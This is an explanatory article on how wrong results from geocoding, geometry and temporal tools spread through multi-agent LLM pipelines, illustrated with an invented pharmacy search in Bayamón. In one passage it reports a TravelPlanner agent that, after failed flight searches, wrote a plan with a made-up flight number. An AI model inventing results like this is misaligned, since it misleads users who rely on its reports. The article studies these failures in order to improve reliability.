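# How errors in external tool outputs spread through multi-agent LLM pipelines, and how systems recover from them

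## What is a planner-executor-fuser pipeline, and what counts as a tool error?

A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a program that has learned to continue text by training on a great deal of it. An agent is an LLM with instructions for a job and permission to call tools, which are outside programs such as a calculator, a search engine or a map service. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents each handle part of a question and work from one another's outputs. If a map service returns the wrong street and an agent passes it along, the later agents can do everything right and still produce a wrong answer.

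Agents call map tools because models know very little about individual streets. In *LimoBench*, Choudhary, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models for the coordinates, distances and nearby shops of places in West Lafayette, Indiana. GPT-6 Luna got 3.1% right from memory and 99.3% right with map tools. The second score shows that the model can use the tools. But the tools and the answer key both draw on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, so an answer that repeated a mistake in the map would have counted as correct.

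### The three roles

The planner breaks a question into steps and assigns them. An executor carries out a step by calling a tool and passes on the result. The fuser merges the executors' results into one answer. These names are generic, and published systems use different names and roles, mostly for the fuser. *GraphPlanner* (2026) has a planner, an executor and a summarizer, which rewrites long material as a short, fluent passage. *Towards AI Search Paradigm* (2025) gives a broader role to its "Writer", which is meant to filter and disambiguate the results of different steps when they disagree. That helps when there is a disagreement, but in many map questions only one tool supplies the location, so nothing else in the run can contradict it.

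*An LLM-Tool Compiler for Fused Parallel Function Calling* (Singh, Karatzas and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "fuser" in a different sense. Its fuser runs before any tool does and groups similar tools, such as "filter by date" and "filter by location", into one combined function to save time. It does not process their results.

SpatialAgent is a well-documented instance of the three roles. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SpatialScore*, built it to answer questions about distances, sizes and camera movement in images and video, with 12 tools such as a depth estimator. In its "Plan-Execute" mode the whole system comes down to three lines:

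plan = planner(question, image; toolbox) = (tool 1, arguments 1), …, (tool k, arguments k)

results = executor(plan) = y1, …, yk

answer = summarizer(results, question, image)

The planner chooses every tool and its arguments before any tool runs, so a strange first result cannot change the second call. As the formulas are written, the summarizer does not receive the plan, so it gets the number a tool returned without the arguments that produced it. This makes it hard to tell whether the tool measured the right thing.

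SpatialAgent's other mode follows ReAct, a method that alternates reasoning with tool calls. An "observer" replaces the planner and chooses one action at a time, after reading a memory of all earlier decisions and results. When the observer chooses to stop, the summarizer receives that memory and the question. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL as the underlying model, Wu and colleagues measured 45.5% accuracy without the agent system, 52.8% with Plan-Execute and 53.8% with ReAct. Most of the gain therefore came from adding the tools and roles, whichever mode was used. One model plays all the roles under different prompts, so the summarizer is not an independent check on the planner's work.

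*MapAgent* (Hasan, Dihan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to everyday map questions, since its tools are built on Google Maps. The planner receives the user's question and a list of modules, and returns a list of pairs, each with a subgoal and the module that should handle it. One of those modules, the map service, has its own "map-tool agent", which acts as the executor. It picks among four tools: Nearby finds places around a location, PlaceInfo fetches an address and opening hours, Route gives directions between two points, and Trip covers several stops. It is prompted to retrieve information and leave the answering to other modules. Two other modules act as the fuser: a solution generator that works out an answer by reasoning, and an answer generator that extracts the final choice and checks it for consistency. The hierarchy seems to improve accuracy, which was 77% with the full design,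 56% without the hierarchy, and 39% when the model had only the raw Google interfaces.

### What the agents hand to each other

The simplest format for passing results between agents is text. MapAgent's map-tool agent passes on lines that give addresses, opening hours, and travel times with distances in brackets, and the solution generator reads them like any other prose. Text is flexible, but details can get lost. For example, an agent that copies a pair of coordinates into a sentence can easily leave out the coordinate reference system (CRS), which defines what the two numbers mean and their units.

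Typed fields guard against that. *DED-Agent* (2026), a system that sets up heat simulations for a laser-based metal manufacturing process, allows no free text between its specialist agents. They read and write one shared state, with the simulation's specification in JSON, a format of named fields. *GeoFaham* (Danish, Hacheme and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft system for mapping disasters, keeps every full result in a common store. Its agents pass each other an identifier and some metadata, such as the coordinate reference system, the bounds and the time range. These designs keep the units and dates attached to the value, but the value itself can still be wrong, as when a latitude field holds the latitude of the wrong house.

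Some systems share a history instead. In *MadAgents* (2026), the orchestrator, planner and reviewer work from the same conversation, and a shared summary replaces it when it grows too long. The agents add only their outputs to this history, not their reasoning. If one agent notices while reasoning that a number looks odd but leaves that out of its output, the others won't know about it.

How much each agent sees is a separate choice. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark of how robust planner-executor systems are, runs them in four modes: both agents keep separate histories, both share one, neither has any, or only the planner has one, which leaves the executor with just the current instruction. Danish and colleagues also show each agent only what its step requires, which saves tokens (the word-pieces that models read and write) and keeps unrelated material out of the prompt. But an executor told only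 to "find pharmacies within 2 km of this coordinate" cannot tell that the coordinate is wrong, because it never had the address.

In *GeoJSON Agents* (2025), a worker performs the map operations and returns the results to the planner, which still has the original question.

### What the tools take in and return

A geocoder turns a place name or address into coordinates, or coordinates into an address. *GCA Framework* (Sheikh, Shehzad and colleagues, 2026) describes a climate assistant, the Gulf Climate Agent, whose geocoder takes the name of a region or city and returns a latitude and longitude with some metadata. Many geocoders also attach a precision label, such as "ROOFTOP" for a match to a single building.

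A geometry tool takes points or shapes, ideally with their coordinate reference system (CRS), and returns a distance, an area, or whether one shape contains another. A temporal tool takes an expression such as "now" or "next Friday", a reference time, and a time zone, and returns a specific date and time.

One call can combine several of these operations. Choudhary and colleagues count a radius search around a named place as two operations, geocoding the name and then searching. MapAgent's Nearby tool accepts a place name and does both in one call. The output that Hasan and colleagues print lists places with their distances and ratings but omits the coordinates of the search centre, so downstream agents can't inspect the geocoding result.

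### A correct run

At 21:00 on Friday 4 December 2026, a user in Bayamón, a Puerto Rican city next to San Juan, asks which pharmacies within 2 km of 12 Calle 5, Urbanización Los Robles, are open now. (An urbanización is a named housing development whose name is part of the address in Puerto Rico. The address, shops and figures are invented.) A correct run goes like this.

1. The planner reads the question and returns a list of steps: locate the address, fix the time, find nearby pharmacies, measure the distances, check the hours. It assigns each step to an executor.
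2. The geocoding executor sends the full address, including the urbanización and the city. The geocoder returns latitude 18.3850, longitude −66.1600, the label "ROOFTOP" and the address it matched. The executor hands on all of that, and adds that the coordinates are in WGS 84, the CRS that GPS uses.
3. The temporal executor sends "now", the time of the request and the zone for Puerto Rico. The tool returns Friday 4 December 2026, 21:00, four hours behind Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). The offset matters, since in UTC it is already one o'clock on Saturday morning.
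4. The search executor sends the category "pharmacy" and a square reaching 2 km north, south, east and west of the address. The place service returns four pharmacies with their coordinates and weekly hours.
5. The geometry executor sends the address point, the four pharmacy points and their CRS. The tool returns four distances in metres. Pharmacy D sits in a corner of the square, more than 2 km away, so it drops out.
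6. The temporal executor compares the Friday hours of the remaining three with 21:00.
7. The fuser receives the question, the time, the precision label, the distances and the hours. It answers that A and B are open, and adds that A closes in an hour.

| Pharmacy | Distance from the address | Friday hours | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 km | 08:00–22:00 | Yes |
| B | 1.43 km | 24 hours | Yes |
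| C | 1.77 km | 08:00–19:00 | No, closed |
| D | 2.38 km | 08:00–22:00 | No, too far |

### Four ways for it to go wrong

The same run can fail in four quite different ways, and it is worth keeping them apart.

- A loud failure announces itself: the geocoder times out and returns an error message instead of coordinates.
- A silent error is a wrong result in the expected format: the geocoder returns a rooftop on another Calle 5, in Ponce on the south coast, and the run lists pharmacies in Ponce.
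- A coarse result is true at a broader level than the task needs: the geocoder returns the centre of Bayamón, 1.6 km from the address, and the answer gains D and loses B, the only pharmacy open all night.
- An agent's own mistake happens while the tools work properly: the executor leaves out the radius and the search falls back on a default of 20 km, or the fuser reads the Saturday row of A's timetable and reports A as closed.

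The 20 km default is real, by the way. It belongs to MapAgent's Nearby tool.

Whether a coarse result does harm depends on the question. If the user had asked for pharmacies "in Bayamón", the city centre would have been a good place to start. The geocoder has returned nothing false in either case, and an accurate precision label would reveal the problem to any agent that read it.

Loud failures dominate the statistics because they are the easiest to count. With GPT-4o in every role, Danish and colleagues recorded errors in 61.3% of GeoFaham's runs, and the system recovered from about 90% of those. With a stronger planner, the error rate stayed the same, but the system recovered from every error. Success here means finishing without an unrecovered execution error, even if the answer is wrong, so silent errors are not counted. The system that recovered every time had an overall quality score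 of 0.914 out of 1.

An executor can sometimes turn a bad value into an explicit error. The map agent in *ReCoQA* (2026), a benchmark of real-estate questions, receives coordinates gathered by other steps and reports an error to its supervisor if they are missing, insufficient or erroneous. Missing coordinates are easy to detect, but erroneous ones are harder to detect if they look like any other point in the city.

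Agents' own formal mistakes have also been measured fairly well. Sheikh and colleagues sorted them into malformed calls, wrong or missing argument fields, and no call where the task needed one. The rates were 19.8%, 11.9% and 6.4% for GPT-5, and 12.7%, 8.3% and 3.9% for their own fine-tuned model. A malformed call doesn't run, so it is easy to notice. A call with the right fields but a wrong value in one of them, such as a radius of 20 instead of 2, would pass as correct under their definition of an argument error. Misreadings are harder to count, and Wu and colleagues give only one example, in which SpatialAgent sometimes mistook the depth of an object in a scene for the distance between objects.

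Hasan and colleagues' error table for MapAgent shows how much such counts can leave out. On MapEval-API, a benchmark of map questions, the planner chose a wrong module in 1.33% of cases, and the map-tool agent chose a wrong tool in 0.76% and passed wrong parameters in 1.46%, for a total of 3.55%. Yet MapAgent's accuracy on the same benchmark was between 66% and 71%, depending on the model. If the error rates and accuracy are both percentages of questions, roughly nine in ten wrong answers had causes that the table doesn't cover. These could include wrong tool results, misread results and faulty answer keys, but the published numbers aren't enough to determine the share of each.

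One of MapAgent's showcase examples contains what looks very much like a silent error. The user is at a Wellington hotel and wants to drive to Kelburn Park, then to Victoria University of Wellington, then back to the hotel. The Trip tool returned a journey of one metre, "1 min (1 m)", between the hotel and the university. The same output lists the hotel in the suburb of Pipitea and the university in Kelburn, yet gives identical times and distances to Kelburn Park from both, as if they stood on the same spot. The solution generator added 5, 4 and 1 minutes and answered 10.

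Hasan and colleagues also ran Chameleon, an older tool-using system, on this question. Its route tool returned 7.6 km and 20 minutes for the drive from the hotel to the university. Two calls about the same pair of places therefore differed by a factor of several thousand, and neither returned an error message. Chameleon lacked the other legs of the trip and gave no answer, which counted as wrong. MapAgent's answer of 10 minutes counted as correct, presumably because the answer key came from the same map data.

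Silent errors and agent mistakes are distinct by definition, but agents often can't tell them apart during a run. Suppose the geocoding executor shortens the address to "12 Calle 5, Puerto Rico" and the geocoder returns a house in Ponce, which is a fair match for that text. The agent made the mistake, and calling the geocoder again with the same text would return the same house. If the executor instead sends the full address and the geocoder ignores half of it, the result is a silent error. The fuser receives the same coordinates in Ponce in both cases and can't distinguish them unless it also receives the query text.

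## How do geocoding, geometry and temporal tools return wrong results that look right?

A geocoder could return a house in Ponce for an address in Bayamón. Padilla (2026), in *Wrong yet Confident*, tested three geocoders on real locations in and around Bayamón. About 1,400 of their results were more than 2 km off, including 20 in the wrong city, and none of them came with an error message.

The locations come from a US Department of Agriculture programme that delivered food house to house in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, and recorded a GPS position at each successful delivery. This produced 32,019 records at 24,501 distinct coordinates, since neighbours and people in the same building often shared a position. In 2025 Padilla ran these coordinates through Google's geocoder, HERE's geocoder and Nominatim, which is free and uses OpenStreetMap.

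### The round-trip test

There were too many addresses (24,501) to check by hand, so Padilla borrowed an idea from software testing. Even if you don't know the correct output of a program, you may know how two of its outputs should relate. Geocoders can convert points to addresses and addresses to points, so converting a point to an address and back should give a point close to the original. The test for each coordinate c is as follows:

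1. Ask the geocoder for the address at c (reverse geocoding). If it finds none, record "no coverage" and move on.
2. Send that address back to the same geocoder and ask for its coordinates (forward geocoding).
3. Measure the distance between this new point and c along the Earth's surface.

That distance is the round-trip offset:

offset = d(c, forward(reverse(c)))

Padilla classes an offset of up to 50 m as high accuracy, up to 200 m as degraded, up to 2 km as critical, and anything larger as a "silent failure". The shares in the table's offset rows are calculated from the addresses each geocoder returned, so they exclude coordinates with no street address.

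| | Google | Nominatim | HERE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates with a street address | 54.0% | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Median offset | 49.2 m | 12.2 m | 13.6 m |
| Largest offset | 56.1 km | 2.3 km | 107.0 km |
| Under 50 m | 50.6% | 95.3% | 91.2% |
| 50–200 m | 29.1% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 200 m–2 km | 10.3% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Over 2 km | 10.0% | 0.04% | 0.5% |
| Over 10 km | 20 cases | none | 10 cases |

Google found an address for the fewest coordinates but had the most large errors. Its 10.0% comes to 1,322 addresses, compared with roughly 100 for HERE and 7 for Nominatim. Of all 24,501 coordinates, about 27% ended the round trip within 50 m of the start with Google, compared with about 73% each with HERE and Nominatim.

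Padilla credits part of Nominatim's result to volunteers who traced roads and buildings all over Puerto Rico for OpenStreetMap after Hurricane María in 2017. Commercial geocoders might do better than free ones in a town without such volunteers, so the result doesn't show that free geocoders are better in general.

The precision labels didn't help identify the worst errors. All 30 results with offsets above 10 km carried their platform's strongest label, "ROOFTOP" for Google and "houseNumber" for HERE. Padilla reports that Google's ROOFTOP results were within 50 m only 50.6% of the time. The rest aren't all wrong, because an offset of 60 m can still mean the right house on a large plot. But a "ROOFTOP" label alone isn't enough for a fuser to treat a location as safe.

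Padilla also argues that the exact failure threshold hardly matters, because good results have errors near zero and catastrophic ones are off by tens of kilometres. This fits HERE and Nominatim fairly well, but not Google, where 39.4% of the addresses have errors between 50 m and 2 km. Lowering the threshold from 2 km to 500 m raises Google's failure rate from 10.0% to 16.9% and HERE's from 0.5% to 3.1%. An error of 1 km is enough to spoil the answer for someone who wants a pharmacy within 2 km.

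### How the addresses go wrong

Puerto Rico's address format causes part of the problem. Homes in an urbanización have lot codes, but Google applies the sequential house numbering used in the mainland United States. For one registered property, Google returned a number on the wrong street, 87 m off, while HERE found the right lot, 22 m off. Padilla attributes to the same mismatch 6,380 coordinates (26% of the total) for which the other two geocoders returned an address and Google didn't.

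The largest errors have a different cause. In Google's 20 cases, reverse geocoding returned an address with the wrong municipality, and forward geocoding then found a real place in that other city, up to 56 km away. In HERE's 10 cases, the result was a business, landmark or public building instead of the home, up to 107 km away.

Geocoding errors can be subtler for rural homes. An address like "KM 12.4 PR-167" names a point on a highway, but the house may be at the end of a long private road. The geocoder finds the right marker, but the result is coarse because it locates the property's entrance rather than the house. Padilla identified six spots where HERE gave several homes the same highway entrance. At KM 12.4, the median offset for four such homes was 5.1 km. Padilla also found a milder version of the problem in 584 coordinates, which were 100 m to 2 km from the dwelling. All three geocoders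 produced some of these.

In one confirmed case, HERE returned a result labelled "houseNumber" that was off by 1,222 m. A driver who trusted it would have stopped at the highway with 1.2 km of private road still to go. This is Padilla's main example of a silent error, but HERE's 0.5% failure rate doesn't include it because the offset is below the 2 km threshold.

Nominatim's mistakes were mostly small. Where OpenStreetMap lacked a rural address, Nominatim's result could include part of a neighbour's address, typically less than 100 m away. The round trip can't reveal errors this small because many correct results have offsets just as large.

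Some failures were easy to see. None of the three geocoders produced a street address for 2,441 coordinates, or 10.0% of the total. (The match with Google's 10.0% is a coincidence.) The share was 18.4% in rural areas and 1.4% in urban ones. Nominatim also returned nothing for all 18,719 forward searches when they were restricted to the country code "PR", because it files Puerto Rico under "US". Changing the code to "US" restored 99.8% of them.

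These visible failures do less damage, since a system that gets no result can ask a person or try something else. Yet the usual way to compare geocoders is by resolution rate, the share of queries that return an address. That measure gives a geocoder a higher score for returning a house in the wrong city than for returning nothing.

### What catches these errors

Padilla compares four ways to detect the failures: the resolution rate, the precision label, agreement between several geocoders, and the round-trip offset.

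| Failure | Resolution rate | Precision label | Several geocoders | Round-trip offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No address found | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, all fail | Not applicable |
| Wrong numbering system | No | No | Yes, they disagree | Yes |
| Wrong municipality | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Business in place of a home | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Highway entrance in place of a home | No | No | Partly | Yes |
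| Wrong country code | Yes | Not applicable | Yes, all fail | Not applicable |

Agreement between geocoders can't reveal a mistake they all make, and it is easy to mismeasure. Padilla found several cases where Google and Nominatim appeared to agree because both returned a street address, but the streets were different.

The last column overstates the evidence for the round trip. Padilla stresses that it detected all 30 errors above 10 km while the resolution rate detected none, but the offset defined those 30 cases, so the test could hardly have missed them. An independent check would start from addresses already known to be wrong and count how many the test flags. Padilla did check 58 cases against street imagery, local knowledge and, for some, the property register. These cases came from a pilot run and represented different kinds of agreement and disagreement, so they can't give an error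 rate for the test.

The bigger limit for a multi-agent pipeline is that the test begins with a known coordinate. As Padilla points out, a system that has the coordinate doesn't need a geocoder. A pipeline usually has only an address. Suppose it geocodes that address first and then starts the round trip from the resulting point. If the first call returned the house in Ponce, the reverse step finds that house's address and the forward step leads back to the same house. The offset is close to zero, and the error passes. (Comparing the place names that went in with those that came out would work better here, and a later section covers that.)

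The test also differs from real use. It gives the geocoder an address that the geocoder itself wrote, in its own preferred format, whereas users type messier addresses. Some of Google's errors arose in the reverse step, which a pipeline that only looks up addresses never performs. The chance that a typed address in Bayamón returns a location more than 2 km off could therefore be lower or higher than Google's 10.0%.

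A team can run the test in advance on GPS points from the area it serves and use the results to choose a geocoder. Padilla suggests automating the test so that it fails when the median offset exceeds 50 m or any single offset exceeds 2 km. On the Bayamón data, Google would pass the first rule by less than a metre, and all three geocoders would fail the second. For individual results, Padilla would let software act alone below 50 m, require a further check up to 200 m and a person's confirmation up to 500 m, and forbid automatic action beyond that.

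These results come from one municipality with unusual addresses, and the rates will differ elsewhere. Padilla tested only Google's standard geocoder. Google also sells a separate address-validation service with special handling for urbanización names, which might have done better. The delivery data remain private to protect the households, so other researchers can't recompute the figures.

### Coordinates from memory

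An executor can also skip the geocoder and supply coordinates from the model's own memory, in the same format the geocoder would use. In *The World As Large Language Models See It*, Abbasi, Weinberger and colleagues (2025) asked two models 100 times each for the coordinates of St. Anne's Column, a monument in Innsbruck, to six decimal places. That implies a precision of about 10 cm, but the root-mean-square error was 268 m for GPT-4o and 317 m for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

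Gemini's answers varied by less than 20 m in each direction, but they centred on a point 316 m too far north, so asking three times as a check would have produced three nearly identical wrong answers. Both models are old and one monument is a small sample, but the result shows that a coordinate can have many decimal places, stay nearly the same across repeated queries, and still be wrong.

### Geometry tools

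Geometry libraries rarely miscalculate. Most errors come from the executor's request, because a coordinate is a pair of unlabelled numbers that can mean several things. Many of these errors are therefore agents' mistakes rather than silent tool errors, though the two look the same to the fuser.

Tools can mix up latitude and longitude because conventions for their order differ. People usually put latitude first, as do many map services, but GeoJSON, a common format for map data, puts longitude first. The address in the pharmacy example is at latitude 18.3850, longitude −66.1600. If the geometry executor swaps the numbers for the address but not for the pharmacies, the address lands in the ocean off Antarctica, more than 11,000 km from the pharmacies, and somebody will probably notice the error.

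Swapping latitude and longitude for every point is worse, because the distances stay believable. The swap moves the points from Puerto Rico to near Antarctica, where the lines of longitude are much closer together. North-south distances shrink by about 60%, and east-west distances grow by about 5%. If pharmacy D is really 2.38 km away to the north-east, the tool returns 1.90 km, and the answer wrongly includes D among the pharmacies within 2 km.

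Software can catch swapped latitude and longitude by rejecting latitudes outside ±90 degrees. This works for Los Angeles, at longitude −118, but not for Puerto Rico, New York or anywhere in Africa, where the longitude is also a valid latitude.

A lost minus sign has a similar effect. The longitude −66.16 becomes 66.16, and the address moves to the Arabian Sea. *Coordinates from Context* (2025) reports this error across several families of models, such as 95.163 instead of −95.163. Its proposed explanation is that some training texts use minus signs and others use letters such as "W" or "S". *GPSBench* (2026), a test of how well models handle GPS coordinates, also lists swapped hemispheres among the typical errors when models convert coordinates between formats. An executor can therefore introduce this error when it rewrites a correct result.

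Units cause the next group of errors. Many geometry functions treat coordinates as points on a flat sheet and return distances in the coordinates' own unit, which is degrees for latitude and longitude. Pharmacy A comes out at about 0.006 and pharmacy D at about 0.022. If the executor then keeps everything below 2,000, treating the values as metres, every pharmacy passes. If it draws a circle around the address with a radius of "2", meant as kilometres, the radius becomes 2 degrees, or more than 200 km, and the circle covers all of Puerto Rico.

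In *GeoContra*, Xiao, Xiao and Zhang (2026) describe faults that leave a script running normally while its analysis is wrong. They had models write analysis scripts for 7,079 tasks with real map data from 15 areas of Greater Boston. The scripts had to run and satisfy a set of geographic rules, such as using suitable units and never returning a negative travel time. DeepSeek-V4's scripts did both in 47.6% of tasks, and Kimi-K2.5's did in 57.7%.

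Those figures show that the fact that a script ran is weak evidence that its analysis is right. They don't show that half of all map calculations are silently wrong, because scripts that crashed or skipped a required method also count as failures. The models also hadn't seen the full list of rules in this part of the experiment.

Confusing degrees with metres is a special case of a mismatched coordinate reference system (CRS). Each common CRS has a number in a registry called EPSG. EPSG:4326 is WGS 84, which uses latitude and longitude in degrees, and EPSG:28992 is the Dutch national grid, which uses metres. On the Dutch grid, the town of Amersfoort lies at about 155,000 metres east and 463,000 metres north. If a script labels those numbers as EPSG:4326 without converting them, the software places the town at 155,000 degrees east, where it overlaps with nothing.

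Han, Lee and colleagues (2026) report this kind of error in *GISclaw*, a system in which models analyse maps by writing Python. In a task on flooding and sinking land, several models wrote the coordinate system EPSG:4326 into their code, although the data used EPSG:28992. The step that combines the map layers failed without an error message, and the resulting maps were nearly blank. A person would notice this at once, but a pipeline that only counts the affected buildings would receive a zero, which is a plausible result.

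Mismatches between two systems that both use metres are harder to spot. UTM divides the world into 60 zones, each six degrees wide with its own metre grid, and the same coordinates recur in every zone. The border between zones 19 and 20 runs close to San Juan. Reading Bayamón's zone 19 coordinates as zone 20 moves the address six degrees east, about 630 km, into the Atlantic.

Web Mercator, the system behind most online maps, stretches the map, so distances measured in its coordinates come out too large. In Bayamón the excess is about 5%, enough to push a pharmacy at 1.95 km past the 2 km limit. In Oslo the distances double. Models are also unreliable when they convert coordinates themselves, without a tool. *GPSBench* found that models failed far more often on conversions to UTM than on those to Web Mercator, and that within Web Mercator they usually got the simple east–west formula right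 and the nonlinear north–south one wrong.

### One point for a whole area

A centroid is the geometric centre of a shape. Tools often use it to represent a whole park, district or building, which saves computation but ignores the shape's extent. Suppose a square park is 1 km on each side and a pharmacy is 100 m outside the middle of one edge. The pharmacy is 600 m from the centroid, so a tool that measures from there will leave it out of a search for pharmacies within 500 m of the park.

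Krechetova and Kochedykov (2025) saw this kind of mistake in *GeoBenchX*, which gave seven models 23 map tools and 202 tasks like those that analysts at development banks and news outlets face. Some models treated centroids as if they were the full areas. Some tried to compute centroids of lines with a tool meant for areas. Others overlooked that a centroid can lie outside its own shape, as it does for a crescent-shaped lake. Asking which district contains that lake's centroid may return a district that the lake never touches.

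Krechetova and Kochedykov don't say how often each error occurred, and the models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025. On the 53 tasks with spatial operations, the best model matched a reference solution 42% of the time. Nearly half of those tasks couldn't be solved with the tools provided, so part of the score depends on whether models gave up when they should have.

*Coordinates from Context* describes a related shortcut. Models had to draw a box around a location described in a text, using a tool that supplied the centre points of the places the text mentioned. They often used the outermost centre points as the edges of the box. If two towns are each 6 km across and their centres are 10 km apart, a box drawn this way is 10 km long, but the towns together span 16 km. The tool's coordinates were correct, but the models treated the centres of places as their outer edges.

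### An array of the wrong shape

Han and colleagues also ran into a true silent error in their own tool. Task 36 in their set was to measure changes in vegetation from satellite images. These images have a separate layer, called a band, for each range of wavelengths, and the vegetation index compares the red band with the near-infrared band.

Python code normally holds the image as a three-dimensional array indexed by band, row and column, so `data[3]` selects the fourth band. But the helper function that loaded the image returned a two-dimensional array of rows and columns, where `data[3]` selects the fourth row of pixels. Because both operations are valid and return numbers, the code ran without an exception and computed a vegetation index from a thin strip of the image.

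GPT-5.4 detected that the values were wrong but searched for the cause for 35 rounds without finding it. After Han and colleagues corrected the helper function, the same model finished the task in 3 rounds. The model's own code was correct for the output the function should have returned, so rereading that code couldn't help much. One line of code printing the array's shape would have exposed the problem.

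### Dates and times

The pharmacy run also depends on the time. When the user asks at 21:00 local time on Friday, a temporal tool that works in UTC, or an executor that fails to pass on the time zone, will treat the time as 01:00 on Saturday and look up Saturday's opening hours. Say pharmacy A opens from 09:00 to 18:00 on Saturdays. It would be closed at 01:00, so the answer lists only B, which is open 24 hours. The user misses A, which is nearer and open for another hour.

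The same fault can go unnoticed for a long time because its effect depends on when someone asks. At 10:00 on Friday morning, the tool uses 14:00 as the current time. A, B and C are open at both times, so the answer is right, and a developer who tests the pipeline in the morning will find nothing wrong. At 16:00, the tool uses 20:00 and reports C as closed three hours early. After 20:00, it also uses the wrong weekday.

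An executor that uses a neighbouring time zone can also pass a test by luck. Puerto Rico stays four hours behind UTC all year, while New York is four hours behind in summer and five in winter. If the executor uses New York time for a place in Puerto Rico, it gets the right answer in July. In December its clock is an hour behind, so the fuser's answer is that A closes in two hours when it actually closes in one.

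Expressions such as "tomorrow" or "within five weeks" also need a reference date, the day from which to count. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a system for doctors' notes in which the language model only finds the phrase, and an ordinary date library, dateparser, counts forward from the date of the visit. "Within five weeks" of a visit on 4 December 2026 means by 8 January 2027. If the software counted from the day it processed the note, say two weeks later, the deadline would move to 22 January, which is wrong but still a valid date. Because the system always counts from the visit, a wrong date can come only from a wrong phrase or a wrong conversion, and a person can inspect both.

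*TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test in which agents plan trips using search tools, contains an early example of a wrong reference date. All its flights are from 2022. One user wanted to travel from Syracuse to Georgia between 16 and 20 March 2022, but the agent, which ran on GPT-4-Turbo, searched for flights on 20 March 2023. It found none and kept getting the date wrong. Eventually it concluded that it had exhausted its options and wrote a plan with a made-up flight number, F1234567.

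The agents of that time solved at most 0.6% of these tasks, so the case is weak evidence of how often current models make this mistake. It does show how an empty result can mislead. The search tool correctly reported that it had no flights for that date, but the agent took this to mean that there were no flights on the route. If the database had also covered 2023, the search would have seemed to work, but the tool would have returned real flights that were a year too late.

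Time expressions can be coarse too. "In March" refers to a whole month, but many tools accept only a full date, and software commonly fills in the first day. Suppose someone asks in December 2026 whether a museum is open in March. The temporal tool returns 1 March 2027, which is a Monday. The museum closes on Mondays, so the pipeline wrongly answers that it is closed in March.

*TERRAQ* (Kefalidis, Plas and Koubarakis, 2025) avoids this in a system that answers questions about satellite images. The system's temporal tool, HeidelTime, uses fixed rules to identify dates. It turns "January 2021" into 2021-01 and leaves the day open. The next component must then interpret 2021-01 as all 31 days of the month. How reliably this works is unknown, because the questions used to evaluate the system contain no dates.

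Finally, a tool can get the date right but use old data. A pharmacy may have shortened its hours since someone last updated the listing. Weekly timetables can also be wrong on holidays. Three weeks after the Friday in the example is 25 December 2026. The timetable still lists pharmacy A as open until 22:00, so unless the place service has separate holiday hours, the pipeline will send people there on Christmas evening. Models' own knowledge can also be out of date. Krechetova and Kochedykov found that models missed recent changes to country groupings, such as the 2024 expansion of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

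### How often models get dates wrong

Some pipelines let the language model convert dates and times. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (2025) tested six models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1, on finding time expressions in text and translating them into code that a computer can evaluate. They scored 0.62 out of 1 on average. The task is demanding and the notation is unusual, so this result probably overstates the difficulty models have with simple phrases like "next Friday".

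The accuracy of models' temporal reasoning also depends on the language and calendar. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested 20 models on tasks such as date arithmetic and time zone conversion in five languages and three calendars. Accuracy fell sharply for languages with little training data and for rarer calendar formats, where the models' tokenizers tend to break up the year, month and day.

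*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) provides the most useful numbers for silent errors because it scores the format and content of each answer separately. Its questions cover irregularities in civil time. For example, one minute after 01:59 is 03:00 when clocks go forward in spring, and some times occur twice when they go back in autumn. Answers must match the correct one exactly. On 500 questions in everyday language, GPT-5-nano got 73.2% right and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite got 57.8%. These are small models and the questions are deliberately hard, so larger models should do better on ordinary dates.

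Yet 95.6% of GPT-5-nano's answers and 96.8% of Gemini's were in a valid format. Subtracting the correct answers shows that GPT-5-nano gave wrong answers that a format check would accept to 22% of all questions, and Gemini to 39%.

Stricter format instructions can make this worse. Phi-4, an open model with 14 billion parameters, first gave answers in a valid format to 54% of the questions and correct answers to 28%. After the prompt spelled out the required format and the conventions of civil time, all its answers were valid and 45% were correct. But the share of answers that were valid but wrong also rose, from 26% to 55%, because answers that used to fail visibly now looked fine.

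## How does one wrong result travel to the final answer?

Suppose the geocoder in the pharmacy example returns latitude 18.3960 instead of 18.3850, which puts the address 1,222 m too far north (the offset Padilla confirmed for one HERE result). It also adds the label "ROOFTOP". Every other tool works correctly. Pharmacy B is due south of the real address, and D is to the north-east. We can ignore C because it is closed at 21:00.

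1. The geocoding executor writes the point into the shared history as the user's address. No other agent looks the address up again.
2. The search executor draws its square around the wrong point, and the place service correctly returns the pharmacies inside it. These include D but not B, which is 2.65 km from the wrong point. No later agent learns that B exists.
3. The geometry executor sends the wrong point and D's coordinates. The tool correctly returns 1.75 km, although D is 2.38 km from the user.
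4. The temporal executor correctly finds that A and D are open until 22:00.
5. The fuser answers that A and D are open and that both close in an hour.

The user gets one pharmacy that is too far away and misses B, the only one open all night. Checking steps 2 to 4 would not reveal the error, because each tool returned the right result for its input. Calling those tools again would produce the same results.

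Other spatial errors spread in the same way. In *GISAgentBench*, a benchmark of map-analysis tasks, Pothuri, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out that one undetected mismatch between coordinate reference systems makes every later distance, area and intersection calculation wrong.

### Why the results agree

The fuser receives two results that agree. The place service lists D near the address, and the geometry tool puts D within 2 km of it. Both tools started from the geocoder's coordinates, so their agreement doesn't confirm that those coordinates are correct.

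They would agree just as well if the geocoder had returned the house in Ponce, because every pharmacy on the list would then be within 2 km of that house. When all the evidence comes from the same point, the fuser is no more likely to flag an error of 70 km than one of 70 m.

Giving the fuser the whole history doesn't solve this. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) studies how false statements spread along a chain of agents, each of which receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. A fuser in such a system has both the address and the coordinates, but it can't detect the mismatch without looking one of them up, because models contain so little information about individual streets.

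### What the summaries drop

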